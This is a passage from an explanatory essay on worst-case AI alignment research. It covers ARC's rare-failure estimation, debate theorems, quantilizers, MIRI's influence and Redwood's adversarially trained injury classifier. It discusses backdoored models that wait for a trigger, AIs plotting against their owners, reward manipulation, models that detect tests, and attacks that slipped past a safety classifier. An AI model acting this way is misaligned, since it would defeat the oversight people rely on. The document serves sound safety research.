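The other purpose was to estimate the chance of a failure too rare to turn up in testing. ARC tried this on real but very small language models, with one, two and four layers, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024). Wu and Hilton fed the models eight kinds of random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words), such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words. They then tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for what comes next.

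To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They chose up to 256 target tokens per kind, with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so counting how often a target appeared would almost always have given zero.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token. They sample from a new distribution in which such inputs are more common, then weight each success to correct for the change. If an input is a thousand times more common in the new distribution than in the original, each success with it counts as a thousandth of a success. One method adjusts the probabilities at each position in the string separately. The other takes a random walk through whole strings, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter together.

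The method closest to a heuristic argument, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, extrapolates from a sample instead of searching. It records the network's internal state just before the output on 65,000 inputs and splits each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It presumes that the parts are independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. It then calculates how many of these would produce the target token. If the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual once in 10,000 inputs, the method can detect this 1-in-100-million event from roughly 10,000 runs.

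A fourth method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. For comparison, Wu and Hilton also calculated the lowest error possible if every token got the same estimate. They measured error as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q the estimate. The error is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The errors below are averages over the eight kinds of input.

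| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search, whole strings | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of search beat the method that presumes independence, whose error also grew with the size of the model. With many more than 65,000 samples, that method improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind the searches. Wu and Hilton concluded that independence was a poor assumption for these networks.

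They remained interested in methods of this kind because a search for an input that triggers a given behavior can fail completely. Suppose a model converts its input into a scrambled string of 256 bits, called a SHA-256 hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but we can estimate the chance of getting it, about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, by treating the bits as random. A dangerous model might likewise react to a signal that its testers cannot produce. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on the same research, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

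A good estimate could also help with training, since developers could adjust the model to lower the estimated chance of disaster. If the estimate comes from a search, this amounts to adversarial training, which means finding bad inputs and training on them. An estimate that didn't require finding bad inputs would allow a new kind of training. But the 2024 experiments were far from achieving this. They covered single tokens, which a developer could filter out, and inputs whose tokens were independent of one another. The disasters that worry ARC would probably involve long sequences of actions.

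### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set itself the clearer target of doing better than random sampling. *Competing with sampling* explains how this would fit into a simple plan for alignment. Developers build a detector, perhaps out of several other AI systems, that marks a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They then search for a distribution of inputs on which catastrophes are as common as possible, and train the model to make them as rare as possible there. This requires repeatedly estimating how common catastrophes are, and sampling is far too slow when catastrophes are rare.

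Suppose the detector raises the alarm only if an output meets three criteria, and a study of the network shows that the criteria are independent. If the chance of meeting each one is one in a million, the chance that the detector flags a catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, while estimating the three chances separately takes about 3 million runs.

ARC doesn't expect real networks to have such a simple structure, or one that people could understand. It imagines an explanation in a formal language, which may be as long as the network and just as unreadable, and an algorithm that turns the explanation into an estimate. ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every kind of network has an estimator, and every setting of the network's parameters has an explanation not much longer than the list of parameters, such that the estimator, using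 that explanation, does at least as well as sampling in about the same time. If sampling uses 1/ε² runs, the estimator's squared error may be at most ε² times the variance of the output. With 10,000 runs of a model that outputs 0 or 1 equally often, that allows a typical error of 0.005.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average output from the structure of the network. ARC has no formal definition of this, but gives an example in which an estimator has an argument that the average output is 0, then runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator should use 1 for the hundred inputs it has checked and still use 0 for all the others, because it has no structural argument connecting the two groups. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation,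 which the estimator may use once it has found it.

The estimator can keep up with sampling when an explanation shows it how to get the answer in fewer runs. Suppose a circuit reads 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, while a simple argument predicts 50 per cent. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 random runs. But if the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, and that by chance 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give a 1, the estimator can run each combination once and get the exact answer. ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

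An early version of the principle had a loophole, since the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closed it by giving the network a second input, chosen at random, and requiring the estimates to be accurate on average over that input. An explanation of limited length can't list the answer for every possible second input.

The explanation also differs from a proof in that ARC doesn't require the estimator to check it. With chip designs, a simple program verifies every line of the proof, so it doesn't matter where the proof came from. An estimator that accepts unverified claims about a network depends on the process that wrote them. ARC's answer is to build the explanation alongside the network, using a second algorithm that records structure as it forms during training. Under the principle, the estimates would then be accurate on average over the random choices made in training. This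 is weaker than a proof about the particular network that training produced, and the average could hide a bad result if it were rare enough.

ARC would allow the second algorithm to use about as much compute as training, which could double the total. In the ELK report, ARC had sought methods that added only a little to the compute needed for training. *Competing with sampling* calls a doubling "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

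Most progress so far has been on random objects. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a method for estimating how much of a sphere lies on the chosen side of every plane in a random set of planes through its centre. It had also made progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. For plain layered networks with random weights, ARC tracks summary statistics, such as averages and covariances, from each layer to the next. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide networks this gives more accurate estimates than sampling, in theory and in practice, without running the network.

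ARC compares this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, because a network has random weights before training begins. The comparison is fair, but nearly all the difficulty may lie in the inductive step. A random network hasn't learned anything, so the presumption of independence should need little correction. Training creates the connections that make the presumption fail, as happened in Wu and Hilton's small models.

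### Two bets, and doubts about them

Christiano went back to ARC as executive director in 2026. *Returning to ARC* (2026) says that the plan depends mainly on two bets. One is that everything a computer does has a good explanation. Mathematicians and physicists usually assume this, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls it the "no coincidence principle". Machine learning looks like an exception. Testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on random mathematics problems shows that it solves most of them, but nobody can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. Christiano thinks machine learning differs only in its complexity, and that this bet is very likely to be correct.

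The other bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Christiano considers this bet much riskier, and puts its chances below 50 per cent. Mathematicians have found thousands of surprising facts by hand and explained them by hand. Gradient descent finds far more complicated things, and Christiano hopes that it could find the explanations too.

Overall, he gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He estimates that its work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He presents this work as a backup in case existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he puts the chance of that failure at 20–30 per cent. If ARC's bet fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six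 to twelve months. An estimate that does worse than sampling has clearly failed, whereas the breaker in the ELK game could always hope to find another counterexample.

David Matolcsi did theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) for just over a year and came away sceptical. His *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) sets out the central difficulties he saw, including the problem of finding explanations at all. ARC recommended his posts to its readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

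To find good explanations, gradient descent needs a score that ranks them. Suppose a model has learned that apples and pears fall. An explanation of its predictions could list each fruit or state one law. A score that penalizes length too little will allow the list, which doesn't cover any other fruit, but one that penalizes length too much will exclude facts that don't follow from any theory, such as somebody's birthday.

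A defender of the programme replied in the comments that ordinary training looks just as hopeless when described this way. A model has too few parameters to memorise every fact of this kind separately, so one could ask how it would ever learn when to compress them into a theory. Yet training finds a model that works. The defender therefore expects that a score for heuristic arguments could also lead to the right trade-offs.

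This is a reason for hope, but ordinary training has an advantage, because anyone can check whether a prediction was right. ARC can measure the quality of an explanation by comparing the resulting estimate with a large sample, as Wu and Hilton did. It can't do this for catastrophes too rare to sample, which are the reason for the project. A researcher at ARC replied to Matolcsi that the best case for the work might be something between the grand plan and an accidental by-product, such as a well-developed formal framework for heuristic arguments.

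Selecting explanations by their score is also dangerous because heuristic arguments can mislead when someone picks them for the answer they give, as Christiano and colleagues described in 2022. They considered letting two sides argue for opposite answers, but found that this doesn't always help. Suppose that 100 of 300 hidden numbers are 2 and the other 200 are −1, so that they add up to 0. One debater wants the total to look high and reveals a 2 on each turn, while the other wants it to look low and reveals a −1. After 50 turns each, the estimate is +50, and it returns to 0 only when they have revealed nearly everything. Christiano and colleagues thought that serious trouble of this kind was limited to badly behaved quantities, but wrote that it would call the entire project into question if it also affected ordinary ones.

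### Proving things about a model of the world

Other researchers went back to formal proof. Tegmark and Omohundro called for it in 2023. The next year, a group led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, which included them both, proposed a framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*: a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world. The guarantee can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

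For example, suppose an AI controls the valves of a chemical plant. The world model describes how the pressure in each tank responds to the valves, and the specification says that no tank may exceed 50 bar. The verifier then proves that no sequence of actions available to the AI can break this limit. Nobody has to understand how the AI chooses its actions, because the proof can cover everything the valves can do. This avoids much of the difficulty that made ARC give up on proofs about networks. But if one of the tanks has rusted and the world model doesn't include rust, the tank may burst at 40 bar even though the proof is correct.

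Andrew Dickson's central objection in 2024 was that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only to the extent that the symbols describe it accurately. He thought nobody could build a good enough description for the threats that worry people most. For example, proving that an AI will not help to make a dangerous virus would require a model of how molecules affect a human body, and biologists cannot simulate even much simpler systems in that detail. He also pointed out that people would have to keep inspecting the physical machinery to know that a proof still applied to it.

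Defenders can answer that engineers already rely on imperfect models by allowing for a margin of error. The plant's designers could assume that any tank may have lost up to a third of its strength. Defenders can also choose easier things to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, which requires a model of a chip and not of a human body. These are good answers for machines that people design, but they leave Dickson's point about viruses mostly unanswered. An AI that talks to people affects the world through what those people decide to do, and nobody has a model of their decisions with known margins of error.

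Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed. The programme aimed to use AI systems to help write the world models and proofs, because writing them by hand would be far too slow.

### A theorem about debate

A third group has proved a theorem about debate, a way of training AI that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. The theorem covers the rules of the training, not the network that results. In debate, one AI answers a question and another attacks the answer. The two AIs break their disagreement into smaller and smaller pieces until a human can judge the last piece directly. For example, a dispute over thousands of lines of software might come down to which version of a library is installed on a computer, which a person can look up.

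Debate's weak point is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into pieces that are all very hard. The honest opponent may know that one piece must be false but be unable to find it. This obfuscated arguments problem arose unplanned in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job. The prover, Alice, still breaks her claim into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, only has to give each one a probability, rather than find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. If Alice has hidden an error so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims. She can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong, so on average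 she doesn't win.

The theorem has two halves. First, an honest prover who breaks the problem up in a suitable way can win against any dishonest estimator. Second, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does. The second half matters more for safety, because it covers the case where the AI tries to get a false answer accepted.

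A suitable way of breaking up the problem has to be "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the main one. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99.9 per cent, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely, but if he gives each 99 per cent, it is only about 37 per cent likely. Nobody can judge single steps that finely, so a correct argument of this kind loses. Suppose instead that she has three independent arguments, any one of which would be enough. If each is 90 per cent likely to be right, her conclusion is 99.9 per cent likely, and if each is 85 per cent likely, it is still 99.7 per cent likely. Software developers do something similar when they write many overlapping tests instead of relying on one long chain of reasoning about the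 code.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only for the first half of the theorem. Without it, the method rejects some true answers, but the honest estimator can still resist false ones. They admit that there may be no stable, efficient way to break up some problems. An AI trained by this method would then be unable to convince anyone of some things it could correctly work out.

The theorem also assumes that human judgement is correct, and it applies only to questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a machine could check by consulting that judgement. It describes what happens at an equilibrium, where neither AI can do noticeably better by changing its strategy, but it doesn't show that gradient descent reaches such an equilibrium. An equilibrium only has to produce correct answers to almost all questions drawn from a given distribution. A model that answered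 honestly except on one question in a billion could satisfy this, so the theorem doesn't remove the need to estimate rare failures.

An early version also had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities, the chance of one claim given others. Three of the six authors found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each claim on its own.

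## Was the worst-case standard inherited from the proof programme?

Christiano had worked with MIRI's researchers since 2012, and the game he later set out at ARC closely resembles their old demand for proof, but without requiring proof. The resemblance doesn't establish that one descends from the other, because Christiano also came from theoretical computer science, where people judged algorithms by their worst case long before anyone worried about advanced AI. The three parts of the old demand (covering every case, stating the premises and being certain) may also have different histories. The evidence mostly suggests that the rule that one bad case is enough to reject a proposal came from computer science. MIRI's influence is clearer in the problems ARC chose and in how ARC replaced certainty with probability.

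### Giving up certainty

In 2013 Christiano wrote a paper with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász on truth in probabilistic logic, a problem related to the Löbian obstacle. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language that can express arithmetic cannot define which of its own sentences are true. If it could, it would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were not true.

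Christiano and the others instead used a language that can express the probabilities of its own sentences. They required that if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the statement that it does has probability 1. A sentence G could then state "the probability of G is below one half". If G's probability were below one half, that statement would have probability 1, but the statement is G itself, so G's probability would be 1. If G's probability were above one half, the statement that it is would have probability 1, so G's probability would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so G's probability must be exactly one half. The rule allows this because it only gives probability 1 to statements that G's probability lies within a range, such as between 0.499 and 0.501. They proved that probabilities satisfying the rule exist for all the sentences of the language at once.

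Christiano and MIRI worked together on how a reasoner can trust itself, and their answer was to settle for slightly less than certainty. MIRI went further in 2016 with logical induction, a method developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market. Suppose the market charges 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if some distant digit of π is a 7, and sevens turn up a tenth of the time. A trader who sells a ticket on each of 1,000 such digits makes about $100. A logical inductor sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited money while risking only a fixed amount, so it learns to charge about 10 cents for these tickets.

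Like MIRI's logical induction, ARC's heuristic arguments assign probabilities to unproved statements, but they derive them from the structure of the problem rather than from a record of past successes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu discussed logical induction in 2022 and explained why it did not do what they wanted. Their discussion is the best-documented link from MIRI to ARC, but the builder–breaker game can't have come from it, because ARC published the game first. MIRI is also an unlikely source for a demand for certainty, since it had itself disclaimed absolute certainty.

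### A problem they had in common

MIRI researchers had also discussed ontology identification, under that name, years before ARC's ELK report. Their usual example was an AI told to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond is defined as carbon atoms bonded in a certain pattern. If the AI later comes to model the world as protons, neutrons and electrons, nothing in its model is labelled "carbon atom", and it needs some way to identify diamonds in the new model. The SmartVault's owners in the ELK report have much the same difficulty, because their predictor may not represent the diamond in terms they recognise.

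Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) connects the human simulator with an older concern, wireheading, in which a system that learns from rewards starts to manipulate the reward signal. Any feedback that fits what the trainers want also fits an accurate model of how they give feedback. Demski thought readers often took talk of wireheading for a confident prediction, when the point was only that the feedback cannot rule it out. If somebody proposed a plan that relied on wireheading, the breaker would ask what happens if the system doesn't wirehead.

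A shared problem is weaker evidence of descent than it looks, because people can run into the same problem separately. John Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022) claims that this is what happened. Wentworth, another alignment researcher, wrote that Christiano, Garrabrant and he himself had all ended up working on ontology identification "by very different paths". In his telling, Christiano got there within months of taking up the builder–breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considered dead ends. I would discount this somewhat, 

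since all three moved in the same small field and read one another's work. Either way, two groups can share a problem and still disagree about what would count as solving it.

### Where the worst case comes from

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how a theorist tests an algorithm that runs on graphs (networks of points joined by lines). The theorist might begin with a roughly described hard case, such as two dense clusters with only two lines between them, then work out how the algorithm would fail there and try to fix the algorithm.

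That graph is hard because an algorithm that explores by following lines at random rarely crosses between the clusters. Suppose each cluster has 1,000 points and each point has lines to 100 others in its own cluster, which makes 50,000 lines per cluster. The algorithm then crosses about once in 50,000 steps. After 1,000 steps it has about a 98 per cent chance of never having left the cluster it started in, so it will probably report on half the graph as if it were the whole. A theorist who wants an algorithm that works on every graph has to account for graphs like this, however rare they may be.

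Cryptographers turned the same attitude into a game with fixed rules. The attacker picks two messages, the defender encrypts one at random, and the attacker guesses which. A scheme passes only if no attacker with feasible computing power can win noticeably more than half the time, the success rate of blind guessing. The definition therefore covers attackers nobody has thought of, and it doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to attack. Christiano mentions having written several proofs of this kind, which rule out large classes of attack.

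One commenter on his post was reminded of Nancy Lynch, who studies distributed computing, in which separate computers cooperate by sending messages. Lynch had described how she and her colleagues would try to prove that a task was impossible, then try to find an algorithm for it, working "in each case until we got stuck". She advised against working only on the impossibility proof, since the task might turn out to be possible.

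A standard puzzle from her field shows how an exchange between builder and breaker can end in a proof of impossibility. Two generals will win only if they attack together, and they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. The builder has the first general send a time for the attack, and the breaker has the messenger captured. The builder adds a confirmation, and the breaker has that captured too. More confirmations don't help, because whoever sends the last one never learns whether it arrived. This objection leads to a proof that no plan always works. Suppose one does, and take the one that needs the fewest messages. If the last message goes missing, its sender notices nothing and attacks anyway, so the other general must attack too. The plan therefore works without that message, which contradicts the assumption that it used the fewest. Christiano hopes for something similar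 when he tries to combine his failure stories into one account of why alignment might be impossible.

Demski remarks that the game is to an extent just the ordinary method of philosophers. For example, some philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief. Someone who reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago has a true belief and good reason to hold it, but most people would not say that she knows the time. This case is very unlikely, but it still counts against the definition.

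So a researcher could have learned the rule in many places besides MIRI. It is also easy to reinvent. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* said the simplest assumption about the facts is that the problem never comes up, and the second simplest is the worst case. MIRI seems to have borrowed from the same fields. Its test for a logical inductor covers every reasonably fast trader, much as the cryptographers' test covers every feasible attacker.

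ARC's later work also fits this history. When ARC estimates the output of a layered network, it promises a given accuracy only on average over the possible weights, not for every set of weights. If ARC had taken the demand to cover every case from the proof programme, it would be surprising for its most mathematical work to relax that demand. Theoretical computer scientists relax it fairly often when a problem is otherwise too hard.

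Christiano was answering whether any similar method had worked before, which is not quite the same as saying where he got the idea, and someone defending a method will naturally pick respectable precedents. Still, all of his came from mathematics and computer science, and his description of what theorists do closely matches the game.

### A guarantee without a proof of good intentions

One result from MIRI looks like a halfway stage between its early hopes and ARC's game. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher there, proposed the quantilizer, an AI that deliberately doesn't look for the best action. It starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those a human assistant might take, ranks them by how useful they seem, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

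Keeping only a fraction q makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely as before. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and c(a) its cost, which is never negative. Then

expected cost of the quantilizer = sum of (p(a) / q) × c(a) over the actions it keeps

This can't be more than the same sum over all the actions, so

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1 / q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

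Suppose a catastrophe costs 1 and anything else costs 0. If the trusted distribution has an expected cost of 0.0001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.01. To check this by counting, suppose 100 of a million equally likely actions are catastrophic. The quantilizer picks at random from the 10,000 that look most useful. At worst, those include all 100 catastrophic actions, and it has a 1 in 100 chance of picking one of them.

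The bound holds whichever actions are catastrophic, so nobody has to define catastrophe in advance, and a breaker may choose the catastrophic actions after seeing the ranking. Demski admired quantilizers for this, and called them "a venerable illustration of the right way of doing things". He contrasted them with Wentworth's hope of finding "true names", concepts so accurate that they hold up however hard an AI optimises for them. Quantilizers stop working if the AI optimises too hard, but the theory specifies the limit. In the example, the bound on the chance of catastrophe reaches 1, and so becomes useless, once q falls to 0.0001.

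The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. A quantilizer that made 100 independent choices, each with a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The guarantee also requires that the trusted distribution is safe and that the AI samples as designed, whereas the builder in the ELK game has to handle whatever training produces. Taylor still stated the premises and covered every case, but gave up certainty about the outcome. This shows that MIRI was also moving towards guarantees of a kind familiar from computer science, but not that Christiano got his standard from MIRI.

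### Stating the premises

The resemblance to MIRI is closest in the demand for stated premises. In 2021, a commenter on *My research methodology* asked Christiano whether his method fitted into the following ranking, which runs from the least to the most demanding standard:

1. Naive alignment: the researcher can tell a story in which the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: the researcher has tried hard to think of failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
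3. Worst-case alignment: the researcher has tried hard and can't think of a plausible failure.
4. Ordinary paranoia: the researcher can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: the researcher can also write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the naive standard and the better ones at the typical-case standard. The commenter assigned the worst-case standard to Christiano and the security mindset to MIRI, but saw traces of that mindset in Christiano's method too. The commenter also pointed out that Christiano would move towards ordinary paranoia if he used a loose idea of what is plausible, and back towards the typical case if he used a strict one.

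Christiano saw little difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia, since the most plausible failure anyone can think of should become less plausible as the work goes on. He described the security mindset as using the same method but stopping later. So he agreed with MIRI about what a finished argument would look like, but this isn't evidence that he learned it from MIRI.

Demski goes further in joining the two. He treats the builder as someone constructing an argument for safety, and lists five properties that the argument should have:

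- It states its assumptions clearly.
- Each assumption is as plausible as possible.
- There are as few of them as possible.
- Every step of the reasoning is sound.
- The conclusion is a meaningful guarantee of safety.

If each assumption independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 77 per cent for five assumptions but only 36 per cent for twenty. Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could fail before no argument was left, which he calls the safety margin. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments, each relying on a different pair. If any one assumption is false, one argument still survives. If each assumption independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, a single argument has an 81 per cent chance of holding, while the chance that at least one of the three holds is about 97 per cent. He warns that people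 could inflate the margin by counting weak arguments. A paper might claim a margin of six, yet a reader who checked the details might find none of its arguments conclusive by her own standards.

On this reading, the players cooperate. The builder tries not to miss a good plan, and the breaker tries not to let a bad one through. Early on, both argue informally, and a good counterexample rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can raise only minor technical objections, the plan probably deserves a more formal treatment. The players may also find that they keep getting stuck on words such as "agent", "optimisation" and "values", which nobody can define well enough. Demski thinks MIRI's deconfusion work belongs here. Christiano gains clarity by making many concrete proposals and breaking them, whereas MIRI tries to clarify the concepts that confuse everybody.

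Demski thought this captured something, but he advised caution about applying it to the actual Christiano or MIRI. That caution is needed because he was interpreting the two approaches after the fact, and two methods can fit a single scheme even if neither came from the other.

Demski's version of the game doesn't need the worst-case standard. The builder can argue for a probability instead, and the breaker then looks for counterexamples that are likely enough to matter. Alex Turner thought the game gave speculative dangers too much weight. In reply, Demski imagined a builder who claims that at least one coin in a series of tosses will land heads, and a breaker who objects that they might all land tails. The chance of that is about 1 in 1,000 with ten coins, which may be too high, but with billions of coins it is small enough for the builder to ignore.

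Cryptography offers a simpler explanation for why Christiano and MIRI want similar arguments. Yudkowsky took the phrase "security mindset" from a cryptographer, and Christiano's favourite precedent for his method is early cryptography. *AI safety mindset*, an essay on how to think about AI designs, also draws on cryptography. It points out that anyone can invent a cipher they can't break themselves, and that the only real test is years of attack by the best cryptographers. It complains that people who want to control AIs by setting them against each other rarely consider how the AIs might defeat the scheme. Their stated premises therefore suggest that Christiano and MIRI both learned from cryptography, rather than one from the other.

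### The game as an exercise

Since 2022 several people have used the game to train new researchers. Wentworth tried a version in the summer of 2022 at MATS, a training programme for people entering the field. As *MATS Models* describes it, about 15 people listed strategies for alignment, how each would fail, how to patch it and how the patch would fail. They wrote this as one giant nested list in a shared document. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants found it unmanageable.

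He hoped participants would notice the same few obstacles turning up all over the tree, and so avoid spending years on problems that don't matter much. He had no idea whether his workshops taught lasting skills, although participants told him that doing them even once was worthwhile. One participant wrote *Content and takeaways from SERI MATS training program* so that others could do the exercises on their own.

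*An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (2023) presents the game as a substitute for experimental feedback, which is hard to get for a technology that doesn't exist yet. In its example, the builder proposes an "oracle", an AI that only makes predictions and so has no reason to act against anyone. The breaker asks what happens if, six months later, a rival company builds an AI that does act. The oracle may be safe, but it hasn't prevented the disaster. The builder then suggests using the oracle to warn people about dangerous projects and to work out how to persuade the rival to stop, and the players begin again. One reader advised beginners to imagine a clever human trying to escape the scheme, because people tend to reason more vaguely about a superintelligence. If that human can't escape, beginners can imagine ten copies of the person thinking ten times as fast.

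People who teach builder–breaker reasoning don't present it as a legacy of proof-seeking alignment. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* treats the ELK report and Christiano's post as outlines of how theoretical research works in general. It criticizes them for explaining little beyond proposing solutions and finding counterexamples, and adds later stages, such as finding a new method that solves an important special case and then extending it to the whole problem.

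The worst-case standard has also partly dropped out. The story that defeats the oracle, a rival company six months behind, is not far-fetched. ARC's breaker may win with an unlikely story, but a player who needs one risks losing in a version proposed by Nate Soares of MIRI, which a reader quoted in the comments on the exercise. Soares describes a way a trained AI might start to misbehave once people put it to use. His opponent answers with a situation from training that would already have corrected such an AI, and Soares looks for a subtler failure. He wins if his opponent has to invent exotic and unlikely training data, and he can lose if he has to claim that the AI learned unnatural concepts.

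## Can a trained system meet a worst-case standard?

Soares's version of the game would suit critics who think no trained system could pass ARC's. Researchers have fooled image classifiers, language models and even Go programs that normally play far better than any human. If every trained system fails somewhere, every proposal will fail a worst-case standard, and the standard will be no use for choosing between them.

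Nearly all the evidence for this charge concerns the worst input to a finished model, but the builder–breaker game is mainly about the worst model that training might produce. Suppose 99 training runs in 100 produce a model that is safe on every input, and the other produces a model that plots against its owners. Each of the 99 models meets a worst-case standard over inputs, but the training method fails a worst-case standard over models. Another method might always produce the same well-meaning model, which makes a bad mistake on one input in a billion.

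### A filter for injuries

In 2022 Redwood Research tried to train a system that would never make one particular mistake, a project Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A second model, the classifier, was supposed to reject any proposal in which a character got hurt. An injury that got past it counted as a catastrophe. Nobody can reduce "injury" to a formula, and in that respect the task resembled the failures that worry alignment researchers.

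The researchers began with 166,210 labelled snippets, about a tenth of which contained an injury. Contractors then tried to write injuries that the classifier would miss. Another language model, GPT-3, paraphrased the successful attempts to produce more. The contractors then tried again with a tool that showed which words most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the new examples added. They set the filter to reject any sentence to which the classifier gave more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being injurious. This rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, but readers liked the sentences that got through about as much as unfiltered ones.

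The average time to find a miss about doubled between the original classifier and the final one, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On ordinary stories, the researchers measured no improvement. They tested the classifiers on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two, and one of the intermediate versions missed three. With so few misses, the final version's true miss rate on snippets with an injury could be from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 340.

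A few months later, Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz, 2022) said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, a colleague spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise its attackers' style rather than getting better at recognising injuries in general.

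He did not conclude that the aim was impossible. The classifier was small, and the team had retrained it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. It had also seen few blatant cases, because the contractors had mostly written borderline ones. Quintin Pope tried the exploding-eyes sentence on GPT-3, which answered wrongly when he asked directly but correctly when he had it go through the text step by step. One of Ziegler's colleagues replied that this was unsurprising, because the sentence came from an attack on a different model. A fair comparison would require attacking GPT-3 with the same tools.

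### What a clean test is worth

Suppose the classifier had caught all of 3,000 injurious snippets. If its true miss rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of catching them all would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The researchers could therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. More generally, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

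Testing for lower miss rates quickly gets expensive. To show that the miss rate is below one in a million, the classifier would have to catch 3 million injuries in a row. Only 2.4 per cent of the test snippets contained an injury, so contractors would have to label more than 120 million snippets, and Redwood had at least two people label each test snippet. Ziegler and colleagues said that they needed better ways to measure such low rates. ARC's methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs are an attempt to provide them.

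The figure also applies only to the distribution that supplied the trials. A run without failures on fan fiction would be weak evidence of how the filter handles newspaper reports, and even weaker evidence of how it handles text written to get past it. If a model can detect a test, the test conditions differ from ordinary use, so even a million trials without a failure may not show how the model behaves outside the test.

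When the worst case covers every model a training method might produce, each trial is a whole training run. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the method produces a bad model less than once in 100 runs, developers would need about 300 runs without a bad model, and a reliable way of recognising one. At $100 million a run, this would cost $30 billion. Testing can therefore set a useful limit on how often one model fails on one distribution, but it can show hardly anything about all the models the same method might have produced.

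### Beating superhuman Go programs

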